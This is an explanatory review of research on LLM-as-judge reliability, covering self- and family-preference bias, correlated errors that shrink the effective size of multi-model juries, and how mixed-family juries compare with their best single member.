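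Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family because those answers are more predictable to them. They recorded the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. The typical probability of a token was about 0.50 when the writer came from the judge's own family and 0.25 when it didn't. Judges also tended to pick the more predictable answer. Controlling for predictability reduced the coefficient for sharing a family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The corresponding odds ratio fell from 1.35 to 1.12, which was still statistically significant.

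This doesn't prove that predictability causes 61% of family preference. Two models trained in a similar way may share a style that they find easy to predict but prefer for some other reason. A judge may also find an answer predictable because the answer is good. In addition, adding a predictor to this kind of statistical model can change another predictor's coefficient even if the added one isn't part of the causal chain. To test for causation, an experiment would have to make answers more or less predictable while keeping their quality the same.

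Other studies suggest that predictability can't be the full explanation. Pombal and colleagues looked at the quarter of programs that nine open-weight judges found most predictable. The judges were still 1.48 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed test when the program was their own. But the same comparison showed no self-preference on a test of following instructions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) varied only the name of the supposed author and found that scores for identical text changed with the label, which familiarity with the text can't explain. Showing judges the names of the models therefore adds a source of bias that is easy to avoid.

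### Other ways to separate bias from quality

Awuni and colleagues compare judges with one another, so their method says nothing about whether the judges are right. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human scores as the reference instead. Their regression explains each score from a judge as follows:

score = constant + leniency of the judge + sensitivity × human score + self-preference (if the judge wrote the answer) + family preference (if a relative did) + effect of the criterion + noise

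Leniency is a separate term because a judge that gives every model high scores isn't favouring itself. The sensitivity term accounts for guesswork, because a judge whose scores ignore quality would have a sensitivity of zero. If self-preference is 0.25, a judge that gives another model's answer 0.40 would give its own equally good answer 0.65.

The researchers applied this to 5,364 answers from nine models, which also acted as judges. Three trained people rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, above all for faithfulness to a source. GPT and Claude judges favoured answers from other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The self-preference was small, but about as large as the 0.02-point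 gap between two good models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The method depends on people and judges having the same tastes in everything except authorship. If a judge likes long answers more than people do, and its own family writes long answers, the regression can count its preference for length as family preference. Controlling for length hardly changed the estimates here. The human ratings were also inconsistent, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, though alpha was low partly because most answers got high marks.

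Chen and colleagues replace the human scores with "gold" judgments, which are majority verdicts from GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. These verdicts agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test items. They measure self-preference as the share of wins a judge gives its own answers minus the share the gold judgments give them. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers 52.3% of wins and the gold judgments gave them 54.5%, a difference of −2.2 points. Rewriting both models' answers in the same style reduced the bias (from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B). Training two models on the same data also reduced it.

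Small models also scored far higher than large ones on this measure, with Qwen2.5-0.5B at 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version at 2.1, but random guessing can produce the same pattern. If a very weak model deserves 8% of the wins and picks winners at random, it will give itself 50%, and its measured self-preference will be 42 points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control to separate self-preference from poor judgement. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model. A judge that votes for the third model's bad answer as often as for its own is judging poorly but not favouring itself. When they reanalysed the data from *Beyond the Surface*, Qwen2.5-0.5B voted for inferior answers about 50% of the time,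 whether they were its own or another model's. Qwen2.5-32B voted for its own inferior answers only 22% of the time, but that was 12 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' inferior answers. The larger model was therefore the better judge, but also the one with real self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons in several earlier experiments, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

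Once studies control for quality, the direction of the bias varies by model. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paired answers that two outside judges had scored as almost equal. They compared how often a judge firmly chose its own answer with a baseline, which was how often it firmly chose a given answer when neither was its own. Of 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three did neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%.

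The direction of the preference can also change with the task. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) held the writer's family fixed, as Awuni and colleagues did, and found that a Gemma judge favoured its smaller relative by 3.8 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harder on its own. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged explanations of the inner workings of neural networks. For accuracy, the Gemini judge put Gemini's explanations 0.23 ahead of GPT's and the GPT judge put them 0.12 ahead, as expected if judges favour their own family. For the quality of the descriptions, however, the GPT judge gave Gemini a larger lead (0.12) than the Gemini judge did (0.09).

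### What a family-balanced jury can cancel

Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced jury of all four families with juries in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The outcomes differed on 18.5% of pairs. Juries with different members also differ in which answers they favour and in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts, so family preference isn't the only reason. Gemma as the only judge disagreed with the balanced jury on 58.3% of pairs, largely because its verdicts depended heavily on order. Removing one family from the balanced jury changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

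A balanced jury cancels family preference only if every judge favours its own family equally, as in the earlier example where the Claude, GPT and Gemini judges each added 1.5 points. If the GPT judge adds 3 points instead, GPT's average rises by one point and the other two families' averages by half a point, leaving GPT half a point ahead. Equal bonuses are unlikely, since some judges favour their own family and others mark it down. A developer with some human scores can do better by estimating each judge's bonus and subtracting it, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend.

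Voting limits the damage from one very biased judge, but it doesn't help when the other judges make the same mistake. On the programming tests, GPT-5 judging alone was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed test for its own programs as for unrelated ones. With a majority vote of five judges from five families, the ratio was still 4.2. GPT-5 had one of the five votes, so at least two other judges must have made each of these errors. Pombal and colleagues found that the five judges tended to pass the same failed tests. Some of the remaining advantage may therefore arise because GPT-5's mistakes are hard to spot.

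Balancing judges across families also doesn't correct a tendency that every family shares. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of how wordy an answer was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Averaging judges from more families would make such ratings steadier but would not make them depend less on length.

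## Errors that judges from different families share

The value of a large jury depends on how often its judges make mistakes on the same items. Researchers summarise this as the number of effective votes, which is how many independent judges would provide as much information as the jury.

### How correlation shrinks a jury

Give each judge a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right. If all the judges have the same error rate, these numbers have the same variance v for each of them, and the average over k independent judges has variance v/k. If the errors of any two judges have correlation r, the average varies more:

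variance of the average = v × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

An average over n independent judges has variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the errors of n judges have an average pairwise correlation of r, the judges count as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. Nine judges therefore count as anywhere from nine votes, when r is 0, down to one, when r is 1. As the jury grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/r, so a correlation of 0.4 limits a jury of any size to 2.5. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for similar respondents, such as members of one household.

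Suppose every judge is right 80% of the time. The table shows how often a majority is right under three assumptions. In the "copying" column, all the judges copy a single draw with probability 0.4 and otherwise decide independently. In the "hard items" column, every judge is right on 8 of every 13 items, and on the other 5 each judge is independently right 48% of the time.

| Number of judges | Independent | Copying | Hard items |
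|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 90.8% | 78.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 92% | 61.5% |

With copying, a majority vote can't exceed 92% accuracy however many judges there are, because the copied draw decides 40% of the items and is wrong on 20% of those (0.4 × 0.2 = 8%). Hard items lower accuracy more. When each judge is right less than half the time, the majority is right less often than any one of them, and adding judges makes it worse.

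The correlation is 0.4 in both columns, so nine judges have 2.1 effective votes in each. This count measures how redundant the judges are, but it doesn't determine how accurate their majority will be, which also depends on whether the shared errors are occasional accidents or come from items that most judges misread.

### Nine judges and 32 judges

Kohli measured the correlation for nine judges from seven families: two GPT models, two Llama models, and one each from Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek. The judges labeled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference tasks. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. A hundred people had also labeled each item, and their most common label served as the reference.

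The nine judges had 2.18 effective votes on MNLI, 2.35 on SNLI and 2.48 on AlphaNLI. The average correlation on MNLI was 0.391, so a jury of similar judges could have at most about 2.6 effective votes, however many judges it had. Five judges already supplied 1.96 of the 2.18 votes. Rewording the prompt, changing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers barely changed the figure. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94, so their reasoning seems to have led them to the same mistakes more often.

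The nine judges tended to be wrong on the same MNLI items. All nine were right on 290 items and wrong on 51, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one. All nine chose the same label on 319 items, and that label was right for 90.9% of them. A developer who sends only disputed items to a person would therefore miss the other 29.

Judges' errors could be correlated simply because some items are hard. To check, Kohli sorted the items into three bands by how much people disagreed about them, and simulated judges that made their usual errors in each band but otherwise erred independently. The simulated majority was right on about 94% of MNLI items, compared with 72% for the real one. The bands measure only how hard items are for people, though. An item that people find easy may still confuse every language model, and the resulting errors would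 count as dependence between judges.

People did better on the same measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for a group of ten. This comparison probably overstates their advantage, because Kohli drew ten labels at random from each item's pool of 100 instead of following the same ten people through the items. If some people consistently read the sentences more strictly than others, their errors would be correlated across items, and drawing labels at random removes that correlation.

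Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave the same three tasks to 32 newer models from ten developers. More than tripling the size of the jury didn't raise the number of effective votes. They then measured how closely the jury's split of votes matched the split among the 100 people, rather than whether each judge matched the most common human label.

| Task | Nine judges, effective votes | 32 judges, effective votes | 32 judges, matching the human split |
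|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 1.97 | 2.30 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 2.23 | 3.75 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 2.00 | 3.44 |

The last column gives the number of randomly chosen people whose labels would match the human split about as closely as the 32 judges' labels do. Suppose people divide 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels. The expected squared distance from this split is 0.54 for one person's label and 0.54/m for the combined labels of m people. If all 32 judges choose the most common label, their squared distance is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26, so on this item they match the split about as closely as two people would (0.54/0.26 ≈ 2.1).

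The unanimous jury in this example made no errors by the first measure. If 12 of its judges had instead chosen the two less common labels, in roughly the proportions that people did, the jury would have made 12 errors by the first measure but scored much higher on the second. The first measure suits a developer who needs one correct verdict, and the second suits one who wants to know how divided people would be, for instance about whether a comment is offensive.

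Li and colleagues also measured how varied the judges' departures from human opinion were, regardless of how large those departures were. By that measure, the jury was worth 4.2 to 6.5 people. But a jury whose departures are varied can still match human opinion poorly, so this figure doesn't mean that the jury can replace that many people. Adding judges of the same kind wouldn't help much. If the average correlation and the other averages stayed the same, even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.4 to 4.0 people in matching the human split.

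### Shared errors and defensible readings

In both studies, an "error" is an answer that differs from the most common human label, which may not have majority support. On 22 of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, the most common label had less than half of the human votes. On average, 35% of people had chosen the judges' answer.

Some of the 51 items do look like mistakes by the judges. Five were among the third of items on which people agreed most. In 26 of the 51, the judges also saw a contradiction where the reference label had none, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the reference labels. If the judges were merely picking among reasonable readings, their choices would probably be more evenly spread.

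Models sometimes reproduce the majority's reading and leave out a serious alternative. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essay answers out of 10. People and models agreed closely on ten of the answers. The dispute was over answers that reached the right conclusion on one question without citing the decisive section of the law. The official marking rules don't specify how to grade such an answer. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

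None of the 26 models adopted the strict examiner's interpretation. Twenty-two gave average grades in or near the two lenient examiners' range, and three averaged between the lenient and strict ranges. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict examiner, averaging 2.33, but it didn't consistently grade in that examiner's range. The lenient group included models of every size and price, from every developer in the study.

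Over all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for three leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and 0.36 for the examiners. The whole difference comes from the one question that the rules don't cover, so it doesn't show that the models are more reliable graders. A high alpha among models from different families can mean that they all settled an open question in the same way. With only three disputed answers and one dissenting examiner, the study is too small to show how often models miss a minority view.

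*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared, on a larger scale, how well models agree with one another and with people. Three people and five AI judges, each from a different developer, scored 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
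|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On linguistic acceptability, two judges agree as well as two people do, but a judge and a person agree only 58% as well as two people. If the judges' scores were just the people's scores with noise added, that noise should also lower the agreement between judges. So the judges must all be responding to something that people don't. The gap is much smaller for task quality, where a judge and a person agree 88% as well as two people. Task quality covers requirements that a reader can check, such as whether the answer does what the question asked.

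As more judges are added, their average approaches the view they have in common, which may differ from the view people share. Mukherjee and colleagues projected how well the average of an unlimited number of such judges would match the average of two people. On linguistic acceptability, the angles they report convert to a correlation that would level off at about 0.40, below the 0.43 that one other person reaches. For hallucinations, the figures are 0.43 for the judges and 0.44 for the person, too close to mean much in a projection from five judges. On task quality, two judges were enough to do better than one person.

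Judges that work in different ways can still share errors. TypeSafe's Jev is a "decision model", which gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, collected the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident on seven sets of graded-scale judgments, then checked what scores three ordinary judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had given the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the judges' errors were independent, the expected figure would be 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that answer to other items with the same label. For Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

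Many of these shared errors may come from cases on which people also disagree. Human raters were split on 62 of the 72 Jev errors from sets with several raters. The two kinds of judge may also be more closely related than their designs suggest. Perplexity built the Decider on a Qwen model and trained it partly on labels from an OpenAI model, and TypeSafe hasn't disclosed Jev's training data.

Models share errors even on tests with an answer key, where ambiguity is a weaker explanation than it is in matters of taste. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often chose an attractive wrong answer.

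### Whether mixing families lowers the dependence

In Kohli's jury, the average correlation was 0.436 for two judges from the same family and 0.389 for two from different families. The same-family average is based on only two pairs. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families: Claude and Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56). Mukherjee and colleagues also found that, on a set of health questions, the three most similar pairs each consisted of judges from different developers.

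Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with 1.93 effective votes, compared with 2.09 for an average group of seven from the same jury. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items, which cancelled any benefit from drawing them from different families. Li and colleagues compared random juries of nine with juries that had at most one judge from each developer. By their measure of variety, the diverse juries were equivalent to 0.1 more people than the random juries on two tasks and no more on the third.

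Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, used an Ising model to separate dependence between judges from their common reaction to the correct answer. The model gives each pair of judges a number called a coupling. A positive coupling means that a "yes" from one judge makes a "yes" from the other more likely, even when the correct answer and all the other votes stay the same. They designed the method to combine verdicts, but the couplings also show which judges' verdicts are linked.

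A conference poster by Balasubramanian and colleagues gives average couplings for three tasks: judging whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate.

| Task | Different families | Two Anthropic models | Two Meta models | Two DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.375 | 0.400 | 0.397 | 0.475 |
| Toxicity | 0.296 | 0.441 | 0.488 | 0.572 |
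| Summarization | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.152 | 0.098 |

Judges from the same family were more closely coupled than judges from different families in eight of the nine cells. The exception is DeepSeek on summarization, at 0.098 against 0.111 for different families, although the poster describes the pattern as consistent. The jury had only two DeepSeek models, so that 0.098 comes from a single pair. Mixing families would reduce dependence substantially on toxicity but hardly at all on relevance, where judges from different families were almost as closely coupled as those from the same family. The method infers the correct answers from the judges' votes, so a mistake that all the judges share can be mistaken for a correct answer and not show up as coupling.

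A lower correlation may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then:

both accept = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but one model is replaced with one that accepts only 10% of false claims, it falls to 6.3%. In this example, using a more accurate second model reduces shared errors more than using a less similar one.

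Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different statistical method, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 while shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These figures come from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and not from the models' written verdicts. They are consistent with the results for written verdicts, where mixing families makes errors somewhat less alike but leaves most of the overlap.

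### More capable models make more similar mistakes

The developer is only one influence on which models err together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results, HELM with 71 models and the HuggingFace leaderboard with 349. When two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

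Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often on HELM and 6.6 points more often on HuggingFace, after adjusting for other characteristics. A shared base architecture added another 7.6 points on HuggingFace. On HELM, choosing two strong models reduced independence more than choosing two from the same company. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers 13.5 points more often on HELM and 5.0 points more often on HuggingFace.

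Part of this effect may come from the tests. Strong models fail few questions, and those they fail are more likely to contain a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer will appear to share a mistake. Models from different companies can also have a common origin. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both failed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

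In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Their measure of similarity adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and it uses the probabilities a model gives to all the options instead of only its final choice.

The language-inference studies suggest the same about newer models. The average correlation among the 32 judges, calculated from the effective votes, was 0.49 on MNLI, 0.43 on SNLI and 0.48 on AlphaNLI. For Kohli's nine older judges it was 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33. Pairs from the same developer can't account for the increase, since they made up only 42 of the larger jury's 496 pairs. Two juries with different members are weak evidence for a trend, but the results show no sign that newer models have become more independent.

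Similarity also affects how judges rate other models. Suppose a judge marks 100 multiple-choice questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 20 of its own answers are wrong. A weaker model gets 60 questions right, including 55 of the 80 that the judge got right and 5 of the 20 that it got wrong. Both models are therefore wrong on 15 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those, the judge counts 55 + 9 = 64 answers as correct, 4 more than the true score. A stronger model that gets 90 right may lose points instead, because the judge rejects every correct answer to a question that it got wrong.

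On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. This bias can look like family preference, but it also benefits similar models from other developers, so choosing a judge from a different company than the model being judged doesn't rule it out.

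### Finding shared errors without labels

Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims two models both accepted in writing were false. They also devised a way to catch some of these errors without knowing the correct answers. Each model separately judges a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one error.

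When two models both accept a claim and its opposite, they have both accepted a false claim, so counting these cases gives a minimum for the number of errors they share. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the check finds those 6 shared errors. It misses the other 4, where at least one model rejected the true claim. For written verdicts, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check found between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It would find even fewer shared errors in models that rarely contradict themselves, and finding the rest would still require labels from another source.

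## Juries drawn from several model families

Verga and colleagues proposed the mixed jury in 2024 as a cheaper and less biased replacement for a single GPT-4 judge. Their jury had three small models: Command R from Cohere, where the team works, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic, and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. They ran six tests. Three used factual questions that a model could answer after one search (from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA), and two used questions that needed several searches (from HotpotQA again and Bamboogle). The sixth used 500 hard requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous chatbots.

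On the factual questions, each judge received a reference answer and decided whether the model's answer contained it. The jury then took the majority verdict. On the Arena requests, the jury averaged its members' scores, because three judges using a five-point scale often had no majority. The table gives the chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) with human annotators on the single-search questions.

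| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Average of the three small judges | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Jury of the three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The jury agreed with people more than GPT-4 did on all three sets, but pooling explains only part of that. On Natural Questions, Haiku alone was already 0.122 ahead of GPT-4, and the jury added another 0.014. GPT-4 also suffered from its prompt. The researchers suspected that it was drawing on outside knowledge when it only had to compare two answers. An instruction not to "overthink" raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725, which cut the jury's lead from 0.136 to 0.038. (The same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse.)

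Pooling helped more on the Arena requests, which tested whether a judge ranked the chatbots as the website's users did. The correlation with the users' ranking was 0.917 for the jury, 0.883 for its best members and 0.817 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 judge ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while users ranked it fourth. The researchers attribute this difference to favouritism.

The three small judges together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, so the jury was seven to eight times cheaper. The saving came from using small models, so it does not extend to a jury of large ones.

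Later studies used larger juries and stronger models, and some chose different members for different items. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor for each of ten judges to estimate when its score would be close to a human expert's, then picked a new jury for each text. On the two tasks where they varied jury size, agreement with people was highest at about five to eight members and fell slightly with larger juries. Later work also compared juries with a harder baseline, their best individual member.

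### The average member and the best member

Kohli's results seem to contradict those of 2024. Compared with its best member on each task, the nine-judge jury was slightly more accurate on MNLI (72.0% against 71.8%) but less accurate on SNLI (77.7% against 84.2%) and AlphaNLI (88.7% against 91.2%). It also scored below its best member on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer (92.7% against 95.5%).

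The two studies used different comparisons. Verga and colleagues mainly compared their jury with GPT-4, which wasn't a member. Kohli reads their result as a win over the average judge, and by that standard Kohli's own jury also wins, since its nine members were right on 67.5% of MNLI items on average, 4.5 points less than the jury. Verga and colleagues' jury scored about the same as its best member on the factual questions, 0.014 and 0.004 higher on two sets and 0.006 lower on the third.

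A jury can be less accurate than its best member even when its judges err independently. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 70% of the time. The two weaker judges outvote the strong one when it is right and they are both wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 8.1% of items. They correct it when it is wrong and they are both right, which happens on 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9% of items. The majority is therefore right on 90 − 8.1 + 4.9 = 86.8% of items, about 10 points above the average member but 3.2 points below the best.

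For this jury to match its best member, each weaker judge would have to be right 75% of the time. At that rate, the two weaker judges would outvote the best judge as often when it was right as when it was wrong (0.9 × 0.25² = 0.1 × 0.75²). Shared errors lower the jury's accuracy further. If the two weaker judges always erred together, they would decide every verdict, and the jury would be right only 70% of the time.

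This helps explain why the 2024 jury did relatively well. Its members were almost equally good on Natural Questions, with kappas between 0.726 and 0.749, so the majority had no much better judge to outvote. They also had a reference answer to compare with, whereas Kohli's judges had to work out the right label themselves.

Redundant members can also lower a jury's accuracy. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges from Kohli's jury raised its accuracy. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was about as accurate as the average member, but it often made the same mistakes as Claude and GPT-4o, so it gave those mistakes an extra vote.

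A jury whose members are less evenly matched can still do almost as well as its best member. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tested how chatbots reply to users with symptoms of psychosis. Gemini, Qwen and Kimi judges answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 replies, such as whether the reply validated a delusion. None of the replies came from the judges' own model families. Agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Their majority vote scored 0.74, which was 0.08 above the three judges' average and 0.01 below Gemini.

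Some juries clearly beat every member. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) had ten models check whether summaries of patients' records contained particular facts, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of seven physicians. The jury agreed with the physicians substantially more than any single model did. On summaries from one system, its kappa was 0.81, against 0.67 for a single physician, though the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.29). As in the 2024 study, the judges were looking for given facts in a text. In that kind of task, mistakes may more often be oversights by individual models, which a majority vote can correct.

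### Different models or repeated votes

Part of a jury's gain could come from asking several times. Yang and colleagues tested this by having one model judge the same pairs repeatedly, with some randomness in its output. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, Qwen3-1.7B had an accuracy of 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. It judged about eight more pairs correctly with five votes than with one.

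This judge is an odd test of voting, however, because it scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so three independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 0.445. The correlation between errors in repeated votes is better evidence. It was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.7, five votes carry as much information as 1.3 independent ones, compared with almost two for five members of Kohli's mixed jury, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed. Yang and colleagues also tried juries of different models, which were again less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

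Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared the sources of variety more directly. Besides the 60 judges of correctness, their study had 120 judges that rated the sentiment or toxicity of sentences, one for each combination of ten models, three prompts and four rating scales. They converted all ratings to a scale from 1 to 7 and measured a judge's bias as the difference between its average rating and the average human rating. They then formed every possible group of three judges that differed only in model, only in prompt or only in rating scale, and averaged each group's ratings.

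Three different models with the same prompt and scale had 28% less bias than a single judge on sentiment and 19% less on toxicity. One model with three different prompts reduced bias less. One model with three different scales reduced bias on toxicity by 25%, but almost entirely because one scale was bad. Judges overrated toxicity on the scale from −3 to 3, and averaging with the other scales diluted that error. Without that scale, the reduction was 5%.

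Different models help here because each tends to rate consistently too high or too low, whatever the prompt. Averaging scores from a model that rates too high and one that rates too low cancels some of the bias, but averaging scores from three prompts given to the same model leaves most of it in place. The largest reductions, 37% on sentiment and 35% on toxicity, came from groups of three models whose prompts and scales could also differ.

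These percentage reductions are small in absolute terms. A single judge's average bias on the seven-point scale was 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, so the best groups removed about 0.03 and 0.06 points. The test also measured only the bias of the average rating, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. The typical error on a single sentence was much larger, at 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity.

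The results also do not isolate the effect of mixing families. The ten models included three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so a quarter of the possible trios contained at least two models from one developer. Neither study compared a mixed jury with an equally accurate jury of different models from one family.

### Biases that a mixed jury keeps

Averaging cancels a bias only if some judges lean the other way. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this in *Safer or Luckier?* by asking 11 judges from five families which of two answers to a risky request was safer. In one test, the right verdict was a tie, because the two answers were identical except that one began with an apology and a refusal. For example, both answers supplied the ten conspiracy-theory tweets the user had requested, but one first said that the chatbot couldn't respond.

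Nine of the 11 judges, including every Llama, Mistral, Claude and GPT model in the study, strongly preferred the version with the apology. Among these nine, the share of comparisons it won exceeded the share it lost by 39 to 97 percentage points, with the largest gap for GPT-4 Turbo. The other two judges were Cohere models. Command R Plus was almost neutral, and Command R preferred the version without the apology. A jury with one judge from each of the other four families would therefore still favour apologies, despite being as diverse as most real juries.

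The researchers also chose a jury of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B because its members had opposing biases. When the order of two different answers changed, the share of wins moved 18 points towards the first answer with Llama and 16 points towards the second with Claude, so these biases nearly cancel. On apologies, however, Llama and Claude were biased in the same direction, by 66% and 46%, and only Command R Plus was neutral. This jury was much less sensitive to surface features than most single judges and did better than the two juries chosen by model size, but apologies and the order of the answers still affected its verdicts.

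Measuring agreement with people did not reveal the problem. The three juries matched the human majority on 70% or 71% of 2,303 pairs, and the best single judge did so on 71%. If safe answers in the test set usually begin with an apology, a judge that simply rewards apologies will often agree with the human raters.

Medical juries can also share a bias, and its direction is hard to predict. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 to score diagnoses of patients at a South African hospital, comparing each with a diagnosis agreed by a panel of two specialists. On a scale from 1 to 5, the jury's scores were about one point lower than the panels'.

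Some of that strictness may reflect what the judges saw. The specialists had read the whole patient record, so they could recognise a reasonable alternative, while the judges saw only the two sets of conclusions. The jury still ordered the diagnoses much as the panels did. Its rank correlation with them was 0.68 for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 0.40 for a second human panel that worked from similarly limited information. (The second panel scored only 30 diagnoses, so its figure is less certain.)

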